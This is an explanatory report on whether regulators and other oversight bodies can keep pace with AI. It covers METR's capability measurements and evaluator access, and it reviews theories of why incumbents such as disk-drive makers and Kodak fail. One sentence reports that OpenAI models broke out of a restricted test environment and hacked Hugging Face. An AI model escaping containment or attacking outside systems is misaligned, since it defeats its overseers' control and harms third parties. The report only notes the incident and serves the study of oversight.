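# Institutional adaptation to transformative technology: can existing oversight bodies stay effective?

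## What is an oversight body, and what would it mean for one to survive?

Institutional adaptation is the process by which established organisations, and the rules they work under, change when the world around them changes. Much of the research concerns why some companies survive a new technology while richer and better-staffed rivals do not, and whether the public bodies that supervise companies keep up with technological change. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made the question about public bodies urgent. The Indian Express reported in September 2026, based on more than 20 interviews with lawmakers, technologists and policy experts, that AI had opened one of the widest gaps ever between policymaking and technology. Darren Jones, a British member of parliament who had worked on technology policy in government, gave a reason: "Governments consider things in time scales of years, not weeks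 or months."

A regulator can keep its offices and budget long after it has stopped making a difference. So it helps to define "oversight body" and "survival" before looking at how such bodies have fared.

### Terms

An incumbent is an organisation already established in a field when a new technology arrives, such as a maker of photographic film when digital cameras came on sale. An organisation has staff, a budget and someone in charge. An institution, in the stricter usage of the social sciences, is a lasting set of rules or practices within which organisations operate. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is an organisation, and the rule that nobody may sell a medicine without its approval is an institution. Many writers use "institution" for both. *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* (Nagar and Eaves, 2026) applies the word to social norms, universities, social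 media, the business corporation and Britain's AI testing institute. The distinction matters here because a rule can remain in force after the agency that enforced it has closed, and an agency can keep operating after its rules have stopped being useful.

An oversight body is an organisation with a mandate to check the conduct of others and some means to correct it. Regulators, courts, legislative committees and audit offices all qualify. The FDA qualifies because it can examine a product and order it off the market if it is faulty, whereas a newspaper can expose the same fault but has no power to make anyone act.

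A transformative technology changes how a large part of the economy and society works, as the steam engine did. Nagar and Eaves think AI may become one if models keep improving at the rate of the past three years. They treat it as a possible "critical juncture", a term from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson for a shock that magnifies small differences between institutions. The standard example is the Black Death, which made labour scarce and pushed up wages all over Europe. In the east, lords used their power to cap workers' pay and serfdom grew stronger, while in the west they did not and feudalism weakened. If AI has a similar effect, the condition of oversight bodies just before the shock could matter a great deal afterwards.

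A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as Mythos, which its maker Anthropic described in April 2026 as too dangerous for the public. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out many steps of a task by itself. A coding agent, for instance, reads a bug report, finds the error, rewrites the faulty lines and runs the tests.

### Five requirements of oversight

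To do its job, an oversight body needs legal authority, access to information, competence, the capacity to act in time and handle the volume of work, and independence. This is a working list for this report and does not come from a statute or standard text. To see what each item means, suppose a company has developed a new heart medicine and asks a national drug regulator for permission to sell it.

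Legal authority means the law forbids the sale until the regulator agrees, and lets the regulator pull the medicine from pharmacies later if it proves harmful. Without that authority, the company could ignore the regulator's verdict.

Access to information means the company has to give the regulator its trial results, including disappointing ones, and open its factory to inspectors. Once the medicine is on sale, doctors and patients report side effects. Most of what the regulator knows still comes from the company, so disclosure rules matter a great deal.

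Competence is the ability to interpret the information a body receives. A reviewer with the right training notices that a drug trial showed lower cholesterol but no fewer heart attacks, or that patients who felt worse dropped out before their outcomes were recorded.

Capacity is the reviewers' ability to decide every application early enough to protect somebody. Ten people may be skilled enough to judge any file very well, but they don't have time to judge a thousand by the end of the month.

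Independence means that the reviewers own no shares in the company and are not seeking a job there, and that a minister cannot order them to approve the medicine. It is a matter of degree, since many drug regulators rely partly on fees from the companies they regulate.

The list overlaps with older ones. Mark Bovens's account of accountability, as Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, summarises it, has three conditions: someone can observe the conduct in question (information), a competent body can demand a justification (debate), and that body can impose consequences (judgment). The five requirements cover the same ground but put more weight on the state of the overseer, meaning its skill, its workload and its distance from the companies. Rost grades six AI governance arrangements on a scale from "strong" to "failing" and gives the FDA's oversight of AI medical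 devices a "strong" for accountability. By early 2025 the agency had authorised over 1,250 such devices, mostly narrow systems whose performance its reviewers could still assess. (These are one analyst's grades, and Rost presents the patterns in them as hypotheses.)

Each requirement can fail on its own, and strength in one does not make up for the absence of another. Rost's example is COMPAS, a commercial statistical tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend and that some American judges consult at sentencing. When a challenge reached the Wisconsin Supreme Court in *State v. Loomis*, the court had all the authority it needed, and anyone with statistical training could have assessed the tool's reasoning, but the developer withheld that reasoning as a trade secret. The court let judges go on using COMPAS, but required written warnings about its limits and barred them from treating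 its score as decisive. A disclosure order would have fixed most of the problem in this case, but it would help much less where the overseer could read every file and still not understand the system.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

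Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that companies grant this kind of access at their own discretion, and that the arrangement falls far short of the independence expected of bank examiners, the comparison Anthropic itself uses. One co-author received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it; METR has since changed its policy so that such an offer would require recusal. METR takes no money from the AI companies. Measured against the five requirements, it has competence, wide but conditional access, independence that critics dispute, and no legal authority. It can publish an alarming finding but cannot order anyone to act on it, so it is an evaluator and not an oversight body in the sense used here.

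### Form and function

A body survives in form if it keeps its name, legal status and procedures, and in function if it can still detect and correct the conduct that lawmakers set it up to check. For the drug regulator, that conduct is the sale of unsafe or useless medicines, whatever technology produces them. Suppose that in some years companies use AI to design medicines far faster than before. The regulator could end up in any of four positions.

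| Outcome | Form | Function | What has happened to the drug regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective continuation | Kept | Kept | It has hired people who understand the new methods, and it still stops unsafe medicines |
| Continuation without effect | Kept | Lost | It issues approvals on schedule, but its reviewers repeat the companies' safety summaries because they cannot check them |
| Replacement | Lost | Kept, by a successor | Lawmakers have closed it, and a new agency with the right skills stops unsafe medicines |
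| Loss of both | Lost | Lost | Lawmakers have closed it, and nobody checks medicines before patients take them |

Replacing an agency looks like failure to its staff, but patients are as safe as before. An agency that continues without having any effect is probably worse for patients than it looks, because they take its stamp of approval to mean that someone has checked.

It is also the outcome that outsiders find hardest to spot. They can easily verify that an agency exists, but if it finds few violations, they cannot tell from a count of its decisions whether companies are behaving well or the agency has lost the ability to see what they do. Better evidence would be whether the agency catches faults that others later confirm, and whether companies change their conduct afterwards. Most real bodies will fall somewhere between the rows of the table, doing part of the job.

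Procedures can run smoothly and still protect the wrong thing. Nagar and Eaves cite a 2024 study of how American social media platforms handled deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos of real people. The platforms took down deepfakes that users reported as copyright infringement but left up those reported as privacy violations, because specific laws covered copyright and not this kind of privacy harm. Political scientists call this drift, when rules stay the same while the technology around them changes. Nagar and Eaves argue more generally that an institution that declines to adapt is still choosing to accept whatever future the pre-AI rules produce by default.

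Strong formal powers do not rule this out. According to The Indian Express, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 lets regulators demand information, order fixes, block a model across Europe and fine a company up to 7% of its annual revenue. But the European Commission's AI safety unit has only about 40 people. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a restricted testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. It was unclear whether regulators could use their powers under the Act, because it generally exempts research and tests that take place before a model's release in Europe.

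### How fast AI is changing

How hard it is to stay effective depends partly on how quickly the thing under supervision changes. The most widely used yardstick for AI is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human expert working time, at which an AI agent should succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks, which come largely from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has the AI agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve of the form

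$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

where $t$ is the time a human needs, $\beta$ describes how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the time horizon. When $t = h$ the exponent is zero and the agent succeeds half the time.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, not how long an agent works alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. The horizon also doesn't mean that an agent can do everything a professional does in two hours, because the tasks are self-contained and have success criteria that a computer can check. The human times are also closer to those of a new hire than to those of someone who knows the project.

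METR first estimated in March 2025 that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) noted that the doubling time might have fallen to four months in 2024. With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) again found a doubling time of about seven months (196 days) over the whole period, but 131 days counting only from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. In the 2026 results, GPT-4, from 2023, has a horizon of under four minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, has one of 320 minutes (confidence interval 170 to 729). METR later corrected a modelling error that affected its measurements, so the individual values are approximate.

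By then the test was running out of hard tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even the enlarged task set "nearly saturated", meaning that the best models could do almost all of it. In May METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. METR had also measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks meant to take a person eight hours or more. Its capacity is limited too. An evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, and after the May update of its chart METR still listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the recent models without a horizon.

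METR published a new round of measurements on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also states in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that called for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

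The doubling time seems fairly solid as a description of METR's tasks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the calculation to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons themselves were less certain. A systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that equal proportional increases in the time horizon are not equally hard for AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

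The more serious doubt is that the trend may not carry over to ordinary work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that it does not, at least not at the same speed. He cites OpenAI's data on its own internal work, where the length of task that models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Evidence on AI research itself is also split. METR's study at Anthropic estimated that AI development there was moving very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI models, while OpenAI, using a similar measure, found only a small increase in the rate at which its own models were improving, as Mother Jones reports.

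The difficulty for an oversight body is clear even without knowing the exact rate, because the body acts much more slowly than AI systems improve. The EU's AI Act took about three years from proposal in early 2021 to adoption in 2024. Over three years, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by about 35, and a four-month doubling time multiplies it by 512. If Naam is right, the growth in real work is much smaller than either figure. Even so, a law drafted for one year's systems would probably apply to quite different ones by the time anybody enforced it.

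## Why do well-run organisations fail when technology changes?

Companies have had to cope with fast-changing technology for much longer than AI regulators have. Their failures are also easier to study, because a company that falls behind loses sales and often closes. Some of these failures are puzzling because the companies had money, good engineers and attentive managers, and many had already built a working version of the new product. Some researchers think the managers made sensible choices for the business they were in. Others think the companies had skills and routines that nobody could have changed in time. The difference matters for oversight bodies because they have skills and routines but no sales to protect.

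### Customers, margins and disk drives

The best-known explanation comes from Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School, who based it on the history of hard disk drives, which store a computer's files. In *The Innovator's Dilemma*, Christensen (1997) calls disk-drive makers the closest thing in business to fruit flies, which geneticists study because their lives are so short. Between the 1970s and the 1990s, the makers moved from 14-inch disks to 8, 5.25, 3.5 and finally 2.5 inches. The economist Mitsuru Igami counted 178 manufacturers over 23 years. In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, Igami (2013) reports that only about half of the major firms that made one generation of drive ever made the next, and that those that did were roughly two years behind the new entrants. The others gradually disappeared as demand for their old drives shrank.

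In its history of the theory, *Disruptive Innovation* (Christensen, McDonald and colleagues, 2018) describes a pattern Christensen noticed in who led each change. When an innovation gave existing customers more of what they already wanted, such as storage capacity, established manufacturers usually led and kept their position. When it produced a smaller, lighter and more rugged drive without improving capacity, new companies led and the established ones languished or failed. Christensen called the first kind of innovation sustaining and the second disruptive. A disruptive technology is at first worse by the measures that main customers use, but improves until it takes over their market.

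Good companies typically improve their products every year, because better products sell at higher margins to demanding customers. Over time, the products tend to become better than some ordinary customers need. Then a cheaper or more convenient product appears that is too weak for most buyers but suits a few whom the established companies serve badly or not at all. Managers at an established company ask their best customers about the new product and learn that they do not want it. The managers forecast a small market and low margins, and the engineers go back to improving the existing product. Meanwhile the new product gets better, and by the time ordinary customers will accept it, the companies selling it have years of experience. The historian Jill Lepore, a fierce critic of the theory, summed up the dilemma as "doing the right thing is the wrong thing" in a 2014 attack excerpted in History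 News Network's *What the gospel of innovation gets wrong*.

The companies that failed often had the engineering skill they needed. *Disruptive Technology Reconsidered*, by Danneels, retells two of Christensen's cases. Seagate, which made 5.25-inch drives for desktop computers, failed for several years to sell its 3.5-inch drives to laptop makers and sold most of them to its old desktop customers. Control Data built 8-inch drives that suited minicomputers but sold nearly all of them to the mainframe market it already served. Danneels concludes that these companies lacked skill at finding and serving new customers.

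An invented example shows how a company can decline a product every year for good reasons and still lose its market. Suppose ordinary customers need a performance of 100 and their needs rise 10% a year. An established company's product starts at 110 and improves 20% a year. A new kind of product starts at 40 and improves 40% a year. It becomes good enough after $t$ years, when

$$40 \times 1.4^t = 100 \times 1.1^t, \quad\text{so}\quad t = \frac{\ln 2.5}{\ln(1.4/1.1)} \approx 3.8$$

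| Year | What customers need | Established product | New product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 110 | 40 |
| 1 | 110 | 132 | 56 |
| 2 | 121 | 158 | 78 |
| 3 | 133 | 190 | 110 |
| 4 | 146 | 228 | 154 |

In year 4 the new product is still far worse than the established one, but it can win because it costs less and customers need a performance level of only 146.

Suppose the established company has one spare team of engineers, which costs $5 million a year. If the team improves the established product, the company sells an extra $20 million worth at a 40% margin. That brings in $8 million, or $3 million after paying the team. If the team works on the new product, the company sells $10 million worth to a small group of buyers at a 20% margin. That brings in $2 million, which is a loss of $3 million after paying the team. A manager who compares the two projects each year will choose the established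 product until year 3.8. A start-up whose team costs $1.5 million makes $500,000 from the same $10 million of sales, and it has no more profitable project for its engineers.

A manager who knew the date of the crossing might accept a few years of losses to keep the main customers. But the date depends heavily on how fast the new product improves. At 20% a year instead of 40%, the crossing comes after 10.5 years, and at 10% it never comes. In year 1 nobody can be sure which rate will hold.

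A public agency has no profit margins, but it has people who send it work and complain when that work is late. If its reviewers spend all their time on applications from existing licence holders, a new product that nobody has to submit may get no attention. The analogy with companies is limited, because a legislature can order an agency to look at something unprofitable.

### Fear of losing one's own sales

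Economists expect delay for a simpler reason, cannibalisation, which is when a company's new product eats into sales of its old one. Suppose a new drive would earn $10 million a year, but an incumbent that launched it would lose $7 million a year in profit on its older drive. The incumbent would gain only $3 million, whereas an entrant with no older drive would gain the full $10 million, so the incumbent has less reason to hurry.

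But an incumbent may have a reason to launch first. If a rival is about to launch the new drive anyway, the incumbent will lose the $7 million whatever it does, and by moving first it may keep the rival out. Economists call this pre-emption. Costs could also raise or lower an incumbent's incentive to innovate. Large old companies may be slow and bureaucratic, which makes innovation expensive, or they may have accumulated research that makes it cheap.

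Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator’s Dilemma*, tried to measure all three forces using the move from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives between 1981 and 1998. He chose these sizes because both went into desktop computers and so competed directly. He first estimated how readily buyers substituted one size for the other, and then what profit a company would earn given the number and type of its competitors. Finally he searched for the costs of innovation that would make the companies' actual decisions look most sensible. Leaving out some random terms, a company that makes only the old drive faces this problem each year:

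$$V^{\text{old}}_t = \pi^{\text{old}}_t + \max\left\{\phi,\; \beta E\!\left[V^{\text{old}}_{t+1}\right],\; \beta E\!\left[V^{\text{both}}_{t+1}\right] - \delta^t \kappa^{\text{inc}}\right\}$$

Here $V$ is the value of the company and $\pi$ is this year's profit. The company then takes the best of three options. It can close and sell its assets for $\phi$, carry on with the old drive, or pay a one-off cost ($\kappa^{\text{inc}}$, which changes over time at the rate $\delta$) and make both drives from next year. The factor $\beta$ makes future money worth less than present money. $V^{\text{both}}$ reflects cannibalisation, because a company that sells both drives competes with itself.

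Igami then ran the model again with companies that ignored one of the three forces. He found that cannibalisation could account for at least 57% of the gap in innovation between incumbents and entrants. It held incumbents back even though they had strong motives to pre-empt rivals and could innovate at substantially lower cost than entrants. In the 2013 draft, where the estimate was 51%, Igami suggested that a good part of what other researchers had attributed to organisational inertia might be due to cannibalisation.

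Igami assumes, rather than observes, that companies perfectly foresee future demand and production costs. Christensen's managers underestimate the new product, but the companies in Igami's model see it coming and still wait because waiting is more profitable. So better forecasting would not necessarily have made incumbents move sooner. The estimate covers one product change in one industry and might be quite different elsewhere.

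If Igami is right about disk drives, more than half of the incumbents' delay came from a profit motive that public agencies mostly lack. An agency funded by fees from existing licence holders is a partial exception. Other explanations do not depend on profit and probably apply better to agencies.

### Skills that lose their value

In 1986, Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson, who studied technological breakthroughs in cement, airlines and minicomputers, distinguished between two kinds of technological change. Competence-enhancing changes build on what established companies know how to do, while competence-destroying changes make that know-how obsolete. For example, a sharper lens makes a lens maker's knowledge more valuable, but an electronic sensor that replaces film makes a film chemist's knowledge much less valuable. According to Danneels, they found that established companies initiated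 the competence-enhancing changes and new companies initiated the competence-destroying ones.

The reasoning is that a company's skills lie in staff, equipment and working habits that it has paid for and cannot easily replace. It has to learn the new technology while still running the old one, and its senior people were usually promoted because they were good at the old one. A new company hires for the new technology from the start. Danneels also cites research by Allan Afuah on how a new technology can make the skills of a company's customers and suppliers less useful. A keyboard maker, for example, might master a new layout easily, but its customers would have to learn to type again.

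Christensen disputed this explanation. He and Joseph Bower observed that established disk-drive manufacturers had repeatedly led the development of technologies that destroyed their own competence, often at great cost, when existing customers needed them. On this view, a company can learn almost anything if its customers want it. That seems plausible for disk drives, where each generation was still recognisably a disk drive, but it is less plausible when the new product comes from a completely different branch of engineering.

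Competence-destroying change directly threatens an oversight body because competence is one of the five requirements of oversight. A regulator could keep all its legal powers while its reviewers' training became outdated, and the universities and testing laboratories it consults could fall behind at the same time.

### The same parts in a new arrangement

Some changes leave most of a product's parts unchanged but alter how they fit together. Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark called this architectural innovation in 1990. Their main evidence came from photolithographic aligners, the machines that transfer a circuit pattern through a mask onto a silicon wafer.

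Early aligners pressed the mask against the wafer, which tended to damage both. Later ones left a very small gap between the two. A machine with a gap used much the same parts as one without, but its accuracy depended far more on how those parts worked together. Kasper Instruments, a leading manufacturer of the older type, added a gap to its own machine. When customers had trouble with it, Kasper's engineers blamed the way the customers were using it. When the Japanese company Canon brought out a successful aligner with a gap, Kasper's engineers examined it and concluded that it was a copy of their own. They recognised all the parts but missed what Canon had changed about how they worked together. Kasper left the industry in 1981.

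Henderson and Clark trace these failures to how companies divide up work. Once a product has settled into a standard arrangement of parts, a company sets up a team for each part. The teams learn what they need to tell each other and what they can ignore, and after some years nobody discusses the arrangement any more. If a rival then changes the arrangement, each team sees a part that looks familiar, and no team has the job of collecting the information that matters, which is about how the parts connect.

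Harvard Business Review's *The Other Disruption* (2016) treats the aligners as a relatively pure case of supply-side disruption, whereas Christensen's kind comes from shifts in customer demand. In a supply-side case, customers may want the new product from the beginning, and the incumbent tries to supply it but is not organised in a way that suits the work. Kasper would therefore have failed even if it had listened more carefully to a different set of customers.

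In a later study of the same industry, Henderson found that extensive experience with a technology could be a substantial disadvantage when a radical change came. But Danneels notes that two of the winners, Canon and Nikon, were established companies from another field that used their experience in optoelectronics to enter this one.

An agency that divides its work by component could have the same blind spot as Kasper. One department might approve a medical device's software, another its electronics and a third its clinical trial, leaving no department responsible for a fault that arises only when a hospital connects the device to other systems.

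### Why reliable organisations change slowly

The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman gave a more general explanation in *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984). They studied which organisations survive and which die out, much as a biologist studies a population of animals. Customers, investors and courts prefer organisations that deliver consistent quality and can account for their decisions and spending. This requires fixed roles and routines, and organisations that manage it tend to outlive those that do not. But the same roles and routines are hard to change, so most surviving organisations will be slow to adapt.

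Hannan and Freeman added that reorganising is itself dangerous. While people learn new routines, an organisation loses the reliability of the old ones and is nearly as fragile as a new company. It may fail before it reaches a structure that would have suited it. They expected this danger to be greatest for changes to core features, such as an organisation's stated mission, lines of authority and basic technology.

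Inertia in this sense is relative to how fast an industry changes. A body that needs three years to reorganise is flexible enough for an industry that changes every twenty years, but not for one that changes every year. METR's measured time horizons for AI have doubled in well under a year, so many bodies that used to be flexible enough may no longer be.

In their article, they deduced their conclusions from assumptions rather than testing them, and some later evidence goes against the idea that experience makes companies inert. Andrew King and Christopher Tucci found that disk-drive makers with more production and sales experience were more likely to enter new parts of the market and less likely to leave the industry. Henry Chesbrough found that companies with larger earlier revenues were also more likely to enter new niches, but that they entered later. Research on newspapers, which Christensen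 and colleagues cite, gives some support to the idea of inertia. It found that newspapers that saw digital media as a threat put more money into it but still struggled to change how they worked.

Hannan and Freeman's argument seems to fit public bodies at least as well as companies. Courts and regulators have to treat like cases alike and give reasons for their decisions, so reliability and accountability are legal duties for them, not just ways to attract customers. But while competitors drive slow-adapting companies out of business, a slow agency usually survives as long as the legislature renews its budget. An agency is therefore more likely than a company to survive after it stops serving its purpose.

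### The dispute over Christensen's evidence

Christensen's explanation is the most influential of these and the most criticised, often over what counts as disruption. In 2004 Erwin Danneels complained that Christensen had never set clear criteria for identifying disruptive technologies. Christensen wrote that they are typically simpler, cheaper, more reliable and more convenient, but did not make clear which of these features were required. Early digital cameras, for example, cost more than film cameras, although they were cheaper to use. DVDs always had better picture quality than videocassettes, and Amazon started in the mainstream market rather than at its bottom end. It was also unclear when disruption happens. Digital photography might have become disruptive when people stopped buying film cameras, or only when the shops that developed film closed.

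Danneels proposed his own definition, in which a disruptive technology changes the measures of performance on which companies compete. Once disk drives had more capacity than some customers needed, for example, size became a reason to choose one drive over another. This definition is clearer, but applying it still requires judging which measures matter. Danneels lists more than a dozen for a car, from acceleration to theft risk.

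Building a theory from past cases also creates a selection problem, because all of Christensen's case studies concerned disruptive technologies that succeeded. A manager deciding whether to invest also has to consider those that fail, such as the Iridium satellite telephone system. If most potentially disruptive technologies fail, ignoring them could be the right policy on average, even though it occasionally ruins a company. Danneels also cites Jay Barney's suggestion that some companies simply guess right and others guess wrong, and that researchers then find reasons for the result. Danneels recommends following a full set of new technologies from the beginning, including those that fail, but admits that this could take several decades of data.

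Other researchers re-examined the disk-drive industry and disagreed about what had happened. David McKendrick and colleagues argued in 2000 that only the move to 5.25-inch drives clearly showed entrants winning and incumbents failing. In the move to 3.5-inch drives, many established companies were late but survived. Danneels cautions against reading too much into such findings. King, Tucci and Chesbrough studied entry and survival, but Christensen claimed that incumbents lose their market lead, and a company can do that and stay in business for a long time.

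Christensen blamed the lack of statistical support on blunt measures, and said that detailed case histories showed the theory at work in one industry after another. Lepore went after those case histories in her article, which the *New Yorker* published in June 2014. She argued that he had picked his cases by hand and that the verdict on a company often depended on the date at which he stopped watching it. Seagate, which had missed the start of the 3.5-inch drive, bought Control Data's disk-drive business in 1989 and was the largest company in the industry by the time *The Innovator's Dilemma* came out. (The point about dates cuts both ways, since Danneels in 2004 could still list Kodak among the incumbents that had successfully embraced digital cameras.)

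History News Network's *Harvard business school professor stunned by Jill Lepore's attack on his book* described the theory Lepore attacked as one of the most widely cited ideas in modern business. Christensen replied in interviews that she had judged the theory by his first book and ignored later work that addressed her objections. Michael Raynor, who wrote *The Innovator's Solution* with Christensen, defended the theory in Deloitte's *Of waves and ripples*. Raynor disclosed that the same Harvard professor, Joseph Bower, had chaired both his and Christensen's doctoral committees.

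### Checking 77 of Christensen's own cases

For *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh consulted at least one expert on each of 77 cases from Christensen's two main books, such as a historian of the industry or a business professor. The experts answered anonymously, and the interviewers did not mention disruptive innovation until the end. The questions covered four elements of the theory: whether incumbents had been improving their products, whether the improvement exceeded what customers could use, whether incumbents could have responded, and whether they floundered, meaning roughly that they lost significant market share. If two experts disagreed on a case, King and Baatartogtokh counted the answer that favoured Christensen.

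| Element of the theory | Cases that fit, out of 77 |
|---|---|
| Incumbents were improving their products | 53 (69%) |
| Improvement exceeded what customers could use | 17 (22%) |
| Incumbents could have responded | 47 (61%) |
| Incumbents floundered | 48 (62%) |
| All four | 7 (9%) |

The seven cases that fitted included Salesforce, Amazon and the accounting program QuickBooks. If the four elements were unrelated, one would expect between four and five of the 77 cases to show all of them by chance. Seven is not much more, which is a problem for a theory in which each element helps cause the next.

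The cases that do not fit Christensen's explanation suggest other reasons for failure. Local butchers lost their trade to large meatpackers in the 1880s because railways and refrigerated wagons let a few big plants serve the whole country. The butchers had used the same tools for decades and were not overshooting their customers' needs. Makers of wood products had no realistic way to become plastics companies, which fits Tushman and Anderson's explanation better. Some incumbents failed to respond partly because oversight restricted them. The American Bar Association limited how much online teaching a law school could offer without losing its accreditation, and regulation kept US airlines from competing on price until 1978.

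King and Baatartogtokh also argue that incumbents can lose simply because they are outnumbered. In at least 30% of the cases, a new opportunity set off a rush, which incumbents joined as eagerly as anyone. But if two incumbents and 100 start-ups each choose a business model, and each has an equal chance of choosing the best one, a start-up will win 98% of the time, even though the incumbents did nothing wrong.

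The survey's least secure figure is probably the one for overshooting. The experts were asked whether products were improving faster than "most customers" could absorb, but Christensen's theory needs only the least demanding customers to have more than they can use, since they switch first. He and Raynor had also described new-market disruptions, where the early buyers previously bought nothing, as with the first personal computers. Such buyers can appear whether or not existing customers have more than they can use. A less strict question would have produced more than 17 matches and so, probably, more than seven full ones. Even so, the other three elements each failed to match in about a third of the cases, and Christensen and Raynor had chosen those cases themselves.

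Christensen and colleagues refined the theory further, arguing that an innovation is disruptive only in relation to a particular company's way of making money. The internet, for example, helped catalogue retailers do what they already did but hurt shops that could not use it to cut their costs. Christensen and colleagues also complain that journalists and managers now call almost any threat a disruption. They searched articles from 1993 to 2016 and found the theory's terms in 66,773 general-interest articles but only 133 academic articles on management.

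The refinements answer some of Danneels's questions and make the theory more accurate about the past. They also make it harder to refute, because a case that fits one version badly may fit another. Predictions are a stricter test, and several have failed. In 1995 Christensen and Bower warned that companies ignoring the 1.8-inch disk drive were repeating an old mistake. When Gary Marks, a manager at a disk-drive maker, publicly disagreed, they told him he was making the error they had described. The 1.8-inch drive later disappeared, while the 2.5-inch and 3.5-inch drives survived. Christensen also expected ultrasound to displace other kinds of medical imaging, and the iPhone to fail. The iPhone was more expensive and better than existing phones, as Cambridge Judge Business School notes, and it still brought down Nokia and BlackBerry.

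In MIT Sloan Management Review, King and Baatartogtokh recommend that managers keep using Christensen's theory as a warning against short-sightedness, but analyse costs, capabilities and competitors in the ordinary way before acting on it. That seems about right for companies. They also give public bodies a further reason for caution. Christensen assumed that managers aim to maximise shareholder value, but 9% of the cases involved nonprofits or regulated utilities, which have other purposes. A community college, for example, may be doing its job when it keeps teaching students who are expensive to teach.

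### How often incumbents fail

Incumbents fail often enough to need explaining. About half of the major disk-drive makers never reached the next generation, and Christensen found that only 4 of 30 manufacturers of cable-operated excavators took up hydraulic machines. Experts thought that incumbents had floundered in 62% of 77 cases. None of these figures is a general rate of failure. The 77 cases were used to illustrate disruption, and Christensen thought that no other industry had changed as relentlessly as disk drives.

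Incumbents do better in studies with broader samples. Rajesh Chandy and Gerard Tellis, whose work Danneels summarises, traced radical innovations in office products and consumer durables over 150 years. After the Second World War, companies that had sold the previous generation of a product introduced about three-quarters of these innovations. This does not directly contradict Christensen, because a company can introduce an innovation and still lose the market for it. Shaz Ansari and colleagues at Cambridge point to more recent research in which many market leaders faltered under a disruptive challenge and then recovered. They suggest that generative AI may favour incumbents, because they can add it to products that millions of customers already use.

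Whether leading firms keep their position when technology changes depends on the country as well as the technology. Chesbrough compared disk-drive makers in the United States and Japan as they went through the same technological transitions. Start-ups displaced the leaders in the United States, while the Japanese leaders changed their own organisations and stayed ahead. Chesbrough traced the difference to how easily experienced engineers could change employers, how much venture capital was available, how closely suppliers and customers were tied to each other, and what the government subsidised and bought.

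## How have some incumbents survived?

Photographic film offers an unusually direct comparison because its two largest makers lost the same market at the same time. The American company Eastman Kodak filed for bankruptcy in January 2012. Its Japanese rival Fujifilm reported a record profit for the year to March 2015.

### What Kodak and Fujifilm knew

Kodak's own documents show that its managers saw digital photography coming, contrary to the popular story. *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey towards Strategic Renewal* (Vinokurova and Kapoor, 2022) draws on annual reports, speeches, internal papers and interviews with 23 former executives and technologists. In the 1950s Kodak worked on a satellite camera that scanned its pictures and sent them to Earth by radio. In 1975 Kodak engineer Steve Sasson built the first portable digital camera. By 1978 the company had correctly forecast that digital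 technology would replace film in the 2000s.

It was much harder to predict when digital cameras would overtake film than whether they would. Canon's first electronic camera, from 1986, cost $2,595 and recorded 380,000 pixels, while most film cameras in use at the time cost under $50 and took pictures with detail equivalent to at least two million pixels. *The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise* (Vinokurova and Kapoor, 2025) reports that Kodak's first digital cameras for professionals sold only 974 units between 1991 and 1994. Digital cameras did not outsell film cameras until 2002. For more than twenty years, then, Kodak's managers lost money whenever they invested in the technology they expected to win, while their investments in film were profitable.

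Fujifilm had much the same warning. It produced a fully digital camera in 1988, according to GLOBIS, a business school, but film kept selling through the 1990s. In 2003, the number of rolls of film that Japanese photo-processing shops handled each day fell from nearly 5,000 to fewer than 1,000 within six months. Fujifilm's chief executive, Shigetaka Komori, admitted in The Japan Times' *Fuji Photo plans to ax 5000 jobs reduce its film lineup* (2006) that the company had expected demand for colour film to fall by 10% a year, when it was falling by more than 20%. Fujifilm's survival therefore does not seem to be due to better foresight.

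### What they did with the money from film

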